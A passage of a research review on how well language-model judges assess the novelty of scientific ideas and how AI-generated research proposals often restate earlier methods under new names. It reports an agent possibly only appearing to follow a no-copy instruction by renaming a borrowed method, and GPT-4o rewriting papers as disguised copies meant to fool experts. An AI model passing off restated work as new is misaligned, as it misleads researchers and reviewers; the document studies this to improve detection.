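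The prompt also encouraged narrow questions by telling the models not to introduce themes from outside the background papers, whereas the real authors could draw on anything they knew. When the team loosened the prompt for Gemini, Gemini rated its new questions about as broad as the papers' own, but their originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In a new set of 50 pairs, the experts still preferred the papers' questions, in 62% and 56% of pairs. The judges moved closer to the experts, with Gemini preferring the generated question in 50% of pairs and DeepSeek in 40%.

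The judges had some reason to score broader questions as less original here, because they were prompted to compare each question only with the background papers and to ignore the wider field. A question about a special rule in shogi is absent from the AlphaZero paper, so it counts as original under those instructions, even if an expert would consider it a minor follow-up.

### The same pairs with a different prompt

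Sternlicht and colleagues took their expert opinions from existing peer reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with its classification in 47 of 50 cases. The team counted a paper as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the less novel group met the opposite conditions. The team excluded everything in between, which left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones, so the judges should have found the two groups fairly easy to tell apart.

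The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 154 ideas, given only the name of a research area, and paired each with a novel paper from the same area, assuming the paper was more novel. With the standard prompt, the six judges, all OpenAI or Anthropic models, chose correctly in 74% to 84% of pairs when people had written both ideas. When one idea was generated, they chose correctly in 40% to 86% of pairs, counting ties as errors.

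Small changes to the prompt had large effects on these mixed pairs. One version told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. Another asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 was right on 93.5% of pairs with the first prompt and 40.9% with the second.

One prompt produced 144 correct verdicts on the 154 pairs and the other produced 63, so at least 81 verdicts must have changed with the prompt, and 86 did. This is evidence of instability even if some of the labels are wrong. Correcting a label would change which of the two verdicts counts as right, but they would still differ, so at least one would be wrong.

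One objection is that the judges answer a slightly different question under each prompt. A judge might predict that reviewers praised the less original idea. Mentioning reviewers also suggests that at least one of the ideas is a real conference paper, so the judge might pick the idea that looks more like one instead of assessing novelty. This could explain why all six judges did better on mixed pairs with the prompt that mentions reviewers, and why Opus 4.6 got every one right. On pairs of human ideas, where both came from conference submissions, the choice of prompt changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points (counting a tie as half right).

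The effect also appeared on pairs that were not hard, and when Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare two idea generators, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. A developer could conclude from the same ideas that either system was more original, depending on the prompt. Results from OpenAI's models changed less in this test, by at most about 7 points.

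### Putting every idea in one format

Human and AI abstracts differ in style, and the judges could have been reacting to that. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore had Opus 4.6 convert every idea into a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. Under the standard prompt, the new format significantly lowered the accuracy of two judges on mixed pairs, by 11.7 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 6.5 for Opus 4.6. The accuracy of the other four changed by less than 5 points. Assuming the plans left out nothing important, presentation alone can change some judges' verdicts.

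But giving all the ideas the same format didn't make the judges less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-5.4 was now right on 90.3% of mixed pairs when the prompt mentioned reviewers and on 22.1% when it didn't. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 96.1% and 50.6%. GPT-5.4 had looked fairly stable on pairs of human ideas, but with the new format its accuracy on these fell to 59.1% when the prompt didn't mention reviewers, 24 points below its standard result.

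Differences in prose style are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the instability, though they could still affect individual verdicts. The plans probably also kept each idea's own terminology, including any new names for old methods.

### Credit for combining familiar methods

The standard prompt includes a warning against trivial combinations of common methods. Removing this warning and two other cautions lowered every judge's accuracy on mixed pairs by 4.9 to 13.3 points, counting ties as half right. Accuracy on pairs of human ideas did not change significantly for any judge.

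This is probably because generated ideas are more often combinations of this kind, and judges give them credit unless told not to. One generated abstract proposed "Spectrum Learning", which combined several standard training methods and added a "supervision-aware attention module" to choose between them. A computer science professor who compared it with a human idea called it a "standard, generic and vague combination of standard things".

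The warning may not explain all of the improvement, however. The other two cautions told judges not to assume details that an idea left out, and not to favor new methods over new analyses or datasets. A vague idea could easily benefit if the judge fills in the missing details. In pointwise judging, though, removing the cautions improved the results of three of the six judges on the same ideas. The cautions had probably made those judges too strict, so they rejected good ideas along with bad ones.

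The professor's comment comes from a check on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel. The professor compared 30 pairs without being told which idea was generated, chose the human idea every time, and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The team had picked 25 of these pairs because Opus 4.6 got them wrong, so the result doesn't mean that experts and the judge usually disagree. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 made only 21 errors in 154 pairs. The check supports the labels in the most doubtful cases, although it rests on one person's opinion.

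### Reluctance to call an idea old

A pairwise judge usually has to rank one idea below the other, but a pointwise judge can avoid calling any idea old. Schopf and Färber had seven models score 277 ideas from ICLR papers on their five-point novelty scale, and gave the models related papers for comparison. The original reviewers' ratings put 15 of the ideas in the lowest category, "not novel", but none of the models identified any of those 15.

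Fifteen ideas is a small sample, but the models did little better on the 60 "marginally novel" ideas, and four of the seven identified none of these either. The models also rarely used the top of the scale. Nearly all their scores were 3 or 4, and five models missed all 34 of the most novel ideas.

The seven models' scores were off by about one point on average. The best two, o3 and GPT-5, were off by 0.93 points, while a judge that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86.

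The models' written explanations mentioned between 85% and 90% of the elements that the reviewers had pointed out as known from earlier work, according to a comparison by GPT-4.1. The models still gave middling or favorable scores. So the problem here seems to be more how the models turn evidence into a score than a failure to find earlier work or an attraction to new wording.

The labels may make the models look worse than they are. Schopf and Färber averaged ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical and empirical "novelty and significance" and sorted the averages into five categories that the reviewers themselves never used. They defined the lowest category as ideas whose every aspect already exists in prior work. A model that applied this definition literally might choose that category much less often than reviewers gave low ratings to papers they found unimpressive.

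*NovBench* compares written comments instead of scores. It gave models the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 papers at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, and compared the models' assessments with the reviewers'. GPT-4o wrote a similar share of positive comments to the reviewers, but fewer negative comments and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model further trained on peer reviews, was much more negative than the reviewers.

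Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?*, report that general models are too positive and specialized ones are sometimes too critical. Training on reviews can therefore reverse a language model's reluctance to criticize. But the task also gave the models little to criticize, because most of the papers had been accepted and the models saw only each paper's claims, while the reviewers had the whole paper and their knowledge of the field. On an automatic measure from 1 to 5 of how closely comments followed those claims, GPT-4o's comments scored 3.7 and the reviewers' 2.8.

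### Are experts a sound standard?

Experts also rated AI ideas as significantly more novel than human ones, and slightly less feasible, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review both human and AI ideas without knowing their source.

The experts in the other two studies judged different sets of ideas, which may be why their judgments seem to contradict this result. The human questions in RQ-Bench came from well-cited papers, and Sternlicht and colleagues used papers with some of the best reviews at a top conference. The researchers in the 2024 study wrote their ideas for that study. The AI ideas also differed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system in the 2024 study generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic and ranked them in a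 tournament, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had one attempt at each idea. Whether experts prefer human or AI ideas may therefore depend more on how researchers chose the ideas than on who wrote them.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports a follow-up in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then rated the finished work. Ratings fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones on every measure, including novelty. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the drop in novelty ratings as 1.05 points for AI ideas and 0.01 for human ideas.

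Carrying out an idea does not change what already existed when it was proposed. Either the first novelty ratings of the AI ideas were too high, or something other than novelty lowered the later ones. Disappointing results may have lowered them, since the AI ideas' effectiveness rating fell from 6.00 to 4.13, and reviewers who see a method fail may rate its originality lower. But the human ideas' overall rating also fell, by 0.63 points, and their novelty rating hardly changed.

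Some proposals may also have sounded new because they were vague. Whoever carries out a vague plan has to choose its components, which reviewers can then recognize. If so, experts who read only the proposals made much the same mistake that people suspect model judges of making, and a judge that agreed with them would also have been wrong. Experts can also miss an old method under a new name if they don't know the earlier paper, and some of the AI proposals from the 2024 study did restate earlier work.

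## AI-generated papers that passed as novel and restated earlier work

The experts who rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones in 2024 had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to assume that each AI-generated document contained copied material and to look for the source.

The experts assessed 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, three on each of 12 topics, with the research agent from the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. Twelve experts received five of these proposals each and assessed the three closest to their own field, often spending more than an hour on one. The other 14 were ten papers by The AI Scientist and four proposals from the 2024 study, which their developers had chosen to publish as examples. Two experts assessed these.

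The scale ran from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the whole method matched the method in one or two earlier papers, part by part. A 4 meant large parts of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. A 3 meant a clear similarity with no exact match, and a 1 meant the idea was completely new.

Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed seven documents (14%) as direct copies of a method and five (10%) as combinations of borrowed methods, or 24% in total. Counting the cases that no source author confirmed, the total is 36%. They found that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. Only two of the 50 documents received a score of 1.

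### One method under two sets of names

The "resonance graph" comes from one of the four published proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi traced the method to *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), which has the same purpose and closely matching steps.

| AI proposal | Lin, Trivedi and Sun |
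|---|---|
| Generate several solution attempts with different prompts | Sample several answers to the same question |
| Compare each attempt with the others for consistency and mutual support | Score how similar each pair of answers is in meaning |
| Build a "resonance graph" that links attempts that support each other | Treat the answers as points in a graph, with the similarities in a weighted adjacency matrix |
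| Compute a "resonance score" from the graph's connectivity and centrality | Compute a score from the graph's degrees or related properties |
| Convert the resonance score into a calibrated uncertainty estimate | Use the score as the uncertainty estimate |

The fourth step sounds the most original, but it has a simple counterpart. Lin and colleagues add up each answer's similarity to all m answers, including itself, to get its degree, d. One of their uncertainty measures is

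U = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m².

Suppose a model answers "Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The two Paris answers have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the Lyon answer. The degrees are then 2.1, 2.1 and 1.2, so U = 1 − 5.4/9 = 0.4. Three identical answers would give 0. Degree is the most basic measure of centrality, so someone following the AI proposal's instructions could arrive at this exact formula.

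The proposal varies the prompt, while Lin and colleagues sample repeatedly from the same one. It also adds calibration, so that answers given 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Varying the prompt might improve the results, and calibrating a score on questions with known answers is routine, but neither change makes the graph new. The proposal is also vaguer than the original because it doesn't specify which property of the graph to use.

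### Who missed the match

Several safeguards could have caught proposals like this one. The 2024 system had a literature check, but it discarded only about 1% of proposals. An earlier step had cut 4,000 ideas to about 200 by removing those too similar to one another. The system therefore found far more repetition among its own ideas than overlap with published work.

By a rough calculation, the literature check caught at most about one restatement in 25. If it discarded one proposal in 100, and 24% of the remaining 99 were restatements, as in the audit, then about 24 restatements passed and at most one was discarded. This assumes that the audited documents are typical of the proposals that passed, which is doubtful because ten of the documents came from a different system.

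The ranking model is less clearly at fault. It compared proposals in pairs to decide which was better overall, and a restatement of a good method can be a good proposal. A high rank therefore doesn't mean the model rated the idea as new.

Human reviewers in the 2024 study were asked directly about novelty. In the published reviews, one expert wrote that Semantic Resonance was related to earlier work on agreement between answers, but had not seen anyone build a resonance graph and use its properties to estimate uncertainty. Lin and colleagues had done this a year earlier, using a graph with a different name. The expert knew the general area but missed the match, and a language model might make the same mistake.

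This case can't establish that the new name was why the match was missed. The literature check may never have found *Generating with Confidence* (2023), or it may have found the paper and failed to recognize the method. Either failure could have happened with standard terms too. The paper's abstract mentions neither a graph nor an adjacency matrix, so a check that compared the proposal with abstracts could have missed the match whatever the proposal called its graph. The expert may not have known the paper.

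Gupta and Pruthi audited finished output, so their sample excluded restatements that a literature check had already discarded. The new names probably helped restatements pass if the check mostly caught those in plain terms, but made no difference if it caught plain and renamed ones equally often. Without data on the discarded proposals, the audit can't show which happened. A direct test would rewrite the 12 confirmed restatements in the terms of their source papers, then run the same literature check and the same judge on both versions.

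The agent's instructions could have caused the renaming. Gupta and Pruthi told a peer reviewer that the agent gives its model retrieved papers with an explicit instruction not to copy or build on them. A model could follow that instruction by finding a different idea, or only appear to follow it by describing the same idea in different words. Nobody has tested whether the instruction makes renaming more common.

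### How far to trust the 24%

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but its peer reviewers had serious reservations. Two worried that experts told to presume copying would find it too easily. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for software bugs. Someone who expects bugs will find more of them, and others can then check whether they are real.

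When source authors checked the experts' ratings, they lowered them by one point in a third of cases and by two points or more in another 22% (four documents). They were often stricter than the experts about what counted as copying, which is reassuring because researchers might be expected to agree quickly that somebody had copied them. But the changes also mean that a single expert's rating was not very reliable. Some of the unconfirmed cases would probably have dropped below 4 if their source authors had replied, so 24% is a better estimate than 36%.

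Missed restatements were harder to correct. Only one expert read each of the 36 new proposals, and an expert who didn't know the source paper could easily have given a restatement a low score. Source authors couldn't correct these scores because nobody had identified their papers as sources. Gupta and Pruthi therefore describe 24% as a lower bound.

The finding of 12 confirmed cases in 50 documents is less convincing because the sample includes the cases that prompted the study. In early exploratory work, Gupta read ten of the published examples and scored six of them 4 or 5. The team checked all six with source authors and included the adjusted scores in the final result. If all six stayed at 4 or above, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate among the other 40 documents is only 15%. If source authors moved some of the six below 4, the rate among the others is higher. The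 sample is also small, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%.

The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with human work. People also reinvent methods and fail to cite them, but the experts didn't check human proposals in the same way. When a reviewer pointed this out, Gupta and Pruthi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract complaints that corresponded to a 4 or a 5 from old peer reviews of 990 human papers from four conferences. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%, depending on the conference.

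This comparison is uneven because those reviewers had many things to assess and weren't told to look for sources, while the experts in the audit spent an hour or more looking for them. Ordinary reviewers had also failed to connect Semantic Resonance with its source. In a fairer comparison, the human proposals from the 2024 study would be mixed with the AI ones, and the same experts would search for the sources of both without knowing who wrote which. There could well still be a difference, but it would probably be smaller than the one between 24% and 6.3%.

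Knowing how often people restate earlier work would help show whether AI systems copy more than people do, but it matters less for evaluating novelty judges. A judge that passes a restatement as new has made a mistake, however common restatements are in human work.

The developers of The AI Scientist, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors, according to the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), a University of Siegen research group that summarized a *Nature* feature. Byeongjun Park, whose own method closely resembled the one in an AI-generated manuscript, did not think the two were similar enough to count as plagiarism. These are reasonable objections to the word "plagiarism", which implies an offense, but a method isn't any newer because a citation was left out by accident.

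### Known techniques under their usual names

Old ideas can also pass as new without any disguise. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the original AI Scientist with GPT-4o on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, a topic they knew well. They supplied two starting ideas, neither really new, and the system generated ten more.

The AI Scientist could run up to ten searches of the database Semantic Scholar to check whether an idea was novel, and read up to ten results per search, including abstracts. It labelled all 12 generated ideas novel, including micro-batching, an established way to train a model on small portions of data at a time, and hybrid matrix factorization, also a known technique.

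The clearest case is e-fold cross-validation, one of the starting ideas. Cross-validation tests a model by repeatedly training it on part of the data and checking it on the rest, and the e-fold version adjusts the number of repetitions to save energy. Beel and colleagues gave the system the name "e-fold cross-validation", and earlier papers on the idea were available on Semantic Scholar under that same name. The resulting manuscript still didn't cite them, so new terminology can't explain the failure.

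Beel and colleagues attribute these errors to keyword searching without a deeper synthesis of the literature. That is plausible for micro-batching, where the system needed to recognize that adding "energy-efficient" to a known technique did not make it new. It is less plausible for e-fold cross-validation, since even a simple keyword search should find papers that use that exact name. The system may have searched for something else, or found the papers and dismissed them.

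The system had rejected some ideas in earlier trials, so it did not label everything as novel. Some of the 12 verdicts may be defensible under a looser definition of novelty. Beel and colleagues accept that some of the ideas might be new within recommender systems, although many only apply an existing technique to a new setting. A judge told to credit new combinations could reasonably pass those, but not e-fold cross-validation.

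The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, a later safeguard in the same system, gave the opposite verdict and recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts the system completed. A common criticism was that the experiments used a single small dataset; the reviewer had not recognized that the ideas were old. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers. A strict reviewer can stop a restatement for unrelated reasons, but it will also stop good work.

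### Other systems and later evidence

Gupta and Pruthi audited systems from 2024, and some later research gives a more favorable picture. The least demanding check is in *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), which describes a server where AI research agents post papers and read one another's work. In the main experiment, the agents wrote 40 papers on prompting methods to help GPT-4o mini solve more mathematics problems. The best method raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%.

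Schmidgall and Moor ran the abstracts of their best-performing papers through three plagiarism detectors and found no plagiarism. When they read the papers, they concluded that most of the methods were variations on existing algorithms, with some new elements. The best one, "Simultaneous Divergence Averaging", generates several lines of reasoning and combines them according to the model's confidence. It resembles self-consistency, an older technique that takes the most common answer from several attempts. Schmidgall and Moor still consider it potentially novel because the details differ. They call for larger audits like Gupta and Pruthi's.

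The two checks tested different things. Plagiarism detectors of this kind look for matching text. Semantic Resonance would probably have passed too, because it shares a method with its source but few distinctive phrases. The same limitation helps people who deliberately disguise copied papers. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal's associate editor describes more than 20 submissions that were apparently AI rewrites of published studies. Their methods, figures and tables closely followed the originals, but their text similarity was unusually low.

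The AgentRxiv papers also show that a method's name can reveal little about the method. One is called "Adaptive Token-Level Gradient Reweighting", which is hard to take literally. Gradients are the signals that adjust a model's internal settings during training, and the agents used GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't provide them. The gain in accuracy is evidence that the agents found useful prompts, but those prompts may not be new.

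It is still uncertain whether newer systems copy less. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) set out to test whether more elaborate systems avoid the copying that Gupta and Pruthi found. Six experts each rated five anonymous proposals, one from each of five systems. Proposals from workflows based on Google's Co-Scientist and on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 for novelty on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.17 for a simple system that drafts, criticizes and revises.

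Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that well-designed systems can reduce copying. The evidence is weak because nobody searched for sources. The experts rated how original the proposals seemed, and that kind of judgment had missed the source of Semantic Resonance. Each average also comes from only six ratings. The more elaborate systems may have produced newer ideas or restatements that were harder to recognize.

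Liu and colleagues have better evidence that AI sometimes produces ideas before they appear in papers. To build a test set for novelty checks, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from 30 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea's contributions with the eight most similar papers in a pool of earlier work and, separately, with the eight most similar from after March 2026. For 407 ideas (14%), at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. Sonnet 4.6 could not have copied the later papers because its training ended in January 2026.

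The other 86% were not necessarily restatements, since an idea could match nothing in either group. Some of the 407 may not be new, because the earlier pool included only papers connected by citation to the starting paper and could have missed a method from another field. Opus 4.6 could also have failed to recognize an old method under a new name. An expert search for the sources of a random sample of these ideas, with human ideas mixed in, would show more clearly how much the newer models copy.

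## Tests of literature search and other corrections

Searching for earlier work is the obvious remedy for restatements, but the research agent behind the "resonance graph" proposal already did that. Gupta and Pruthi describe its literature check, which has five steps:

1. The model reads the proposal and writes a query for Semantic Scholar.
2. It reads the results and uses them to write the next query. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if it has collected 100 papers.
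3. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the top ten.
4. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and decides whether the two are substantially the same.
5. The software discards the proposal if any comparison finds a match.

Other agents use similar steps with different limits. CoI-Agent, for example, searches only three times.

New vocabulary can hide a match during the search, the ranking or the comparison. If the source reaches the comparison for a share f of restatements, and the model recognizes a share r of those, the check catches a share f × r of all restatements.

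### Reworded copies

To measure the two parts separately, Gupta and Pruthi took 480 papers on 12 topics in language technology and had GPT-4o rewrite each title and abstract as a disguised proposal with the same method. They told it to change the terms and the motivation, and to choose wording that would fool even an expert who compared the two texts. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused such requests.) They then tested whether two models could detect the copying.

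| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The first row gives r, which was about 0.89 for both models. If r was the same for the papers the search found, then f was 0.513 / 0.888 = 58% for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Claude missed about 49 of every 100 copies. It would have missed 11 of these even when given the source, and it missed the other 38 or so because it never compared them with the source. Finding the source was therefore the main bottleneck, as Gupta and Pruthi conclude.

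The database contained the sources, because the papers all came from the agent's earlier searches. Either the queries failed to find them again or the ranking left them out of the top ten. The test used half the usual limits (five rounds and 50 papers), so a longer search might have found more.

It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the new terms. A search can also miss a paper when the proposal uses standard terms, and there was no comparison set of copies in the original vocabulary.

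The 89% may also be too high for real restatements. One copy, "Contextual Horizons", was a disguised version of LongRecipe, a method for training models to handle longer texts. It renamed "position index transformation" as "adaptive positional encoding transformation" but kept the original's figures, including an 85% reduction in computing resources and one day of training on a single 80 GB processor. Claude cited the matching figures as evidence of copying. A newly generated idea has no results yet, so it would rarely contain such clues.

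The test did not measure false alarms, because all 480 proposals were copies. A model that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. There is some indirect evidence that Claude did not label proposals as copies so readily, since the agent's check, which also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely discarded a proposal in ordinary use. There is no similar evidence for GPT-4o. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that GPT-4o caught more copies without a search because it had written them, but it may also have been more likely to label any proposal a copy.

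The check caught half of the deliberate copies but, by the rough estimate given earlier, at most about one in 25 restatements in the expert audit. One likely reason is that the agent shows its model the papers it has retrieved and tells it not to copy them. The remaining restatements would then come mostly from papers that the agent's searches tend to miss, whereas the deliberate copies all came from papers those searches had found.

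Two existing tools did even worse. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning and keyword, and the plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tested. For the audit's 12 confirmed restatements, OpenScholar listed the source of one and Turnitin listed none.

### Retrieved papers that misled a judge

Sternlicht and colleagues found that giving judges abstracts from the literature made little difference. For each idea, Claude Opus 4.6 identified up to three main contributions and wrote five search queries, and the judge received the most relevant abstract for each query. Pointwise judging was scored mainly by macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy at identifying novel ideas and its accuracy at identifying the others. A perfect score is 1. On the set that mixed conference papers with generated ideas, adding the abstracts changed the six judges'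 scores by between −0.02 and +0.05, and only one change was statistically significant. In pairwise judging, the largest gain was 16 percentage points, for Opus 4.5, partly because it gave fewer ties.

The average can change little even when many individual verdicts change. Judging by its published scores, GPT-5.4 passed 70 of the 154 novel ideas and none of the 154 generated ones without literature. With five abstracts per idea, it passed 81 novel ideas and 8 generated ones. Sternlicht and colleagues report that 22 of its correct verdicts became wrong. Eight of these must be its verdicts on the generated ideas it passed, so 14 novel ideas lost a correct verdict and 25 gained one.

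They examined ten of the verdicts that became wrong and found that the papers it was given had misled the judge in opposite directions. One novel idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, tree-sliced Wasserstein and Sobolev metrics. Without literature, GPT-5.4 identified both ingredients as old but judged their combination new, as the reviewers had. Once it had a paper on each ingredient, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

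The other example is ChemoSense, a generated proposal to represent tastes and smells through their links with images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rejected it as a "broad composition of known components". After reading the abstracts of five related papers, it called the idea novel because none of them combined all these elements. It treated a combination missing from those abstracts as if it were missing from the whole literature. The prompt encouraged this by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

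Sternlicht and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, search the web without limit and reason at length. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the mixed set, 0.11 below Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Unlimited searching therefore did not solve the problem. But the comparison is between different models, so measuring what the search contributed would require also testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the same ideas without search.

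### Finding a source and weighing novelty

These results are compatible with those of the test on disguised copies because the tasks differ. Each disguised copy had one source that was enough to show it was copied, and a model that didn't remember that source had to find it. Searching raised the detection rate by 50 percentage points for Claude and 36 for GPT-4o, compared with judging the proposal alone.

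Most of the generated ideas in the other study probably had no single source. They tended to be loose combinations of familiar methods, which GPT-5.4 could reject from memory. For the conference papers, Sternlicht and colleagues had to exclude each paper's own preprint and anything published after 1 March 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, because a search could otherwise make a new paper look like a copy of itself. The search therefore had no exact match to find, and the judge had to decide whether partial overlap made an idea unoriginal.

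Conference papers whose originality was disputed by reviewers fall in between. Some had a specific close predecessor; one reviewer, for example, called a submission "extremely close to NEAT", an earlier method. On the set of human ideas alone, adding literature raised the macro-F1 of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by about 0.06 each but did not help Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.1.

The two studies also used models from different generations, and newer models may write better search queries. A single test could measure both missed copies and false alarms by giving each judge disguised copies, vague combinations and new ideas, with and without a search.

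### Specialized judges and a cheap prompt

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) presents the Idea Novelty Checker, which was built to improve both the search and the ranking. It searches with keywords and with the whole text of the idea, which can match passages in papers that use other keywords. It narrows the results to 100 papers by similarity in meaning, and GPT-4o then picks ten by comparing each paper's application area, purpose, mechanism and evaluation with the idea's. This comparison could help with renamed methods, because a restatement usually keeps its source's purpose. Finally, GPT-4o judges the idea's novelty using 15 examples labelled by experts.

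One test used 58 ideas that were not novel. The full system identified 52 of them, but only 8 when the model ranked papers by general relevance instead, and 3 with a keyword search alone. The two rankings shared eight of their ten papers on average, so the other two would have to include the crucial paper very often to explain the gap between 52 and 8. The test also had no novel ideas, so it couldn't show whether the system wrongly labels novel ideas as not novel.

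A second test used only 32 ideas, of both kinds, and gave every system the same ten papers for each idea. The Idea Novelty Checker was right on 26 and the prompt from the 2024 research agent on 25. Shahid and colleagues describe this one-idea difference as about 13% higher agreement with experts. Two of the researchers had labelled the ideas, and they judged novelty only against each idea's ten papers, because in an earlier round they had sometimes relied on their own knowledge. Their labels therefore can't show whether the search had missed an important paper.

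Sternlicht and colleagues later tested the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's novelty judge on their mixed set and compared both with their own cheapest prompt, which used no search. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Model | Novel ideas passed (of 154) | Generated ideas passed (of 154) | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prompt | Opus 4.6 | 111 | 1 | 0.85 | $2.59 |
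| AI Scientist's judge | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 54 | 0.77 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 89 | 0.64 | $30.66 |
| Cheapest prompt | GPT-5.4 | 88 | 3 | 0.77 | $4.77 |
| AI Scientist's judge | GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 | 0.48 | $28.41 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 142 | 117 | 0.53 | $31.10 |

The specialized judges scored lower with both models. With GPT-5.4, the Idea Novelty Checker passed most of the generated ideas, while the AI Scientist's judge rejected nearly everything. A weak search alone would not explain both failures.

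Different thresholds might explain the results. Under the Idea Novelty Checker's definition, an idea is novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from those of every retrieved paper, or if it combines these in a new way. Many vague combinations meet that definition, but the benchmark required enough novelty for a top conference. Shahid and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's judge, using GPT-4o, reached no conclusion on 18 of their 32 ideas, and the software counted these as not novel. If the judge often reached no conclusion with GPT-5.4 too, that would explain why so few ideas passed.

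### Warning the judge about style

A literature search doesn't stop a judge from responding to confident prose. Ji and colleagues tried to correct this without changing the judge. They used SciStyleExtractor, a small model that reads each idea first and writes a note for the judge. The note identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral presentation, and includes advice, such as not to reward elaborate phrasing.

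To train the extractor, they gave one copy of a judge an ideal note and another copy the extractor's note. Training then reduced the difference between the two judges' probabilities for each possible output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where P comes from the judge with the ideal note and Q from the other. It is zero when the two agree completely.

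The table shows averages over the four general-purpose judges, using SciStyleBench's three measures.

| Correction | Style Bias Index | Stronger version scored higher | Plain strong idea beat packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Instruction to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Note from a general language model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Note from SciStyleExtractor | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

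Telling judges to consider the influence of style made little difference on average. It made the smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, worse on all three measures. With the same instruction, Qwen3.5-27B recognized the stronger version in 73% of pairs, up from 46%, but its bias index rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The strict instructions that Li and colleagues gave to reviewers of full papers had not reduced sensitivity to wording either.

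Notes from a general language model probably made the judges overcorrect. With these notes, Qwen3.5-4B chose the plain strong idea every time it was paired with a packaged weak one, but its bias index doubled to 1.28. A judge that heavily penalized any persuasive writing would produce this pattern, and it would underrate good ideas that were written persuasively.

SciStyleExtractor did much better at helping judges recognize substance than at making them ignore style. The small drop in the average bias index comes entirely from the two smallest judges. The index rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The extractor may also have learned to spot the kinds of rewrite in SciStyleBench. A note that a text is hollow would nearly tell the judge the right answer, and real authors' hype may be harder to recognize. A fairer test would use exaggerated proposals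 written by people.

### Reading a judgment from the model's internal states

Schopf and Färber found that models tend to give middling scores even when their written reasons match the reviewers'. *Think-Probe-Respond* tests whether a model's internal states contain a better judgment than the score it writes. The model reasons about an idea using verbal descriptions of the five grades, without numbers. When it finishes, a simple classifier (logistic regression) predicts the grade from the numbers that represent the model's state in the last layer. The model then writes an explanation to fit that grade.

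The classifier learns from human-rated ideas, and the language model needs no further training. Across nine open models, this method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% relative to the best alternative. It also identified some ideas in the lowest and highest grades, something prompted models almost never did.

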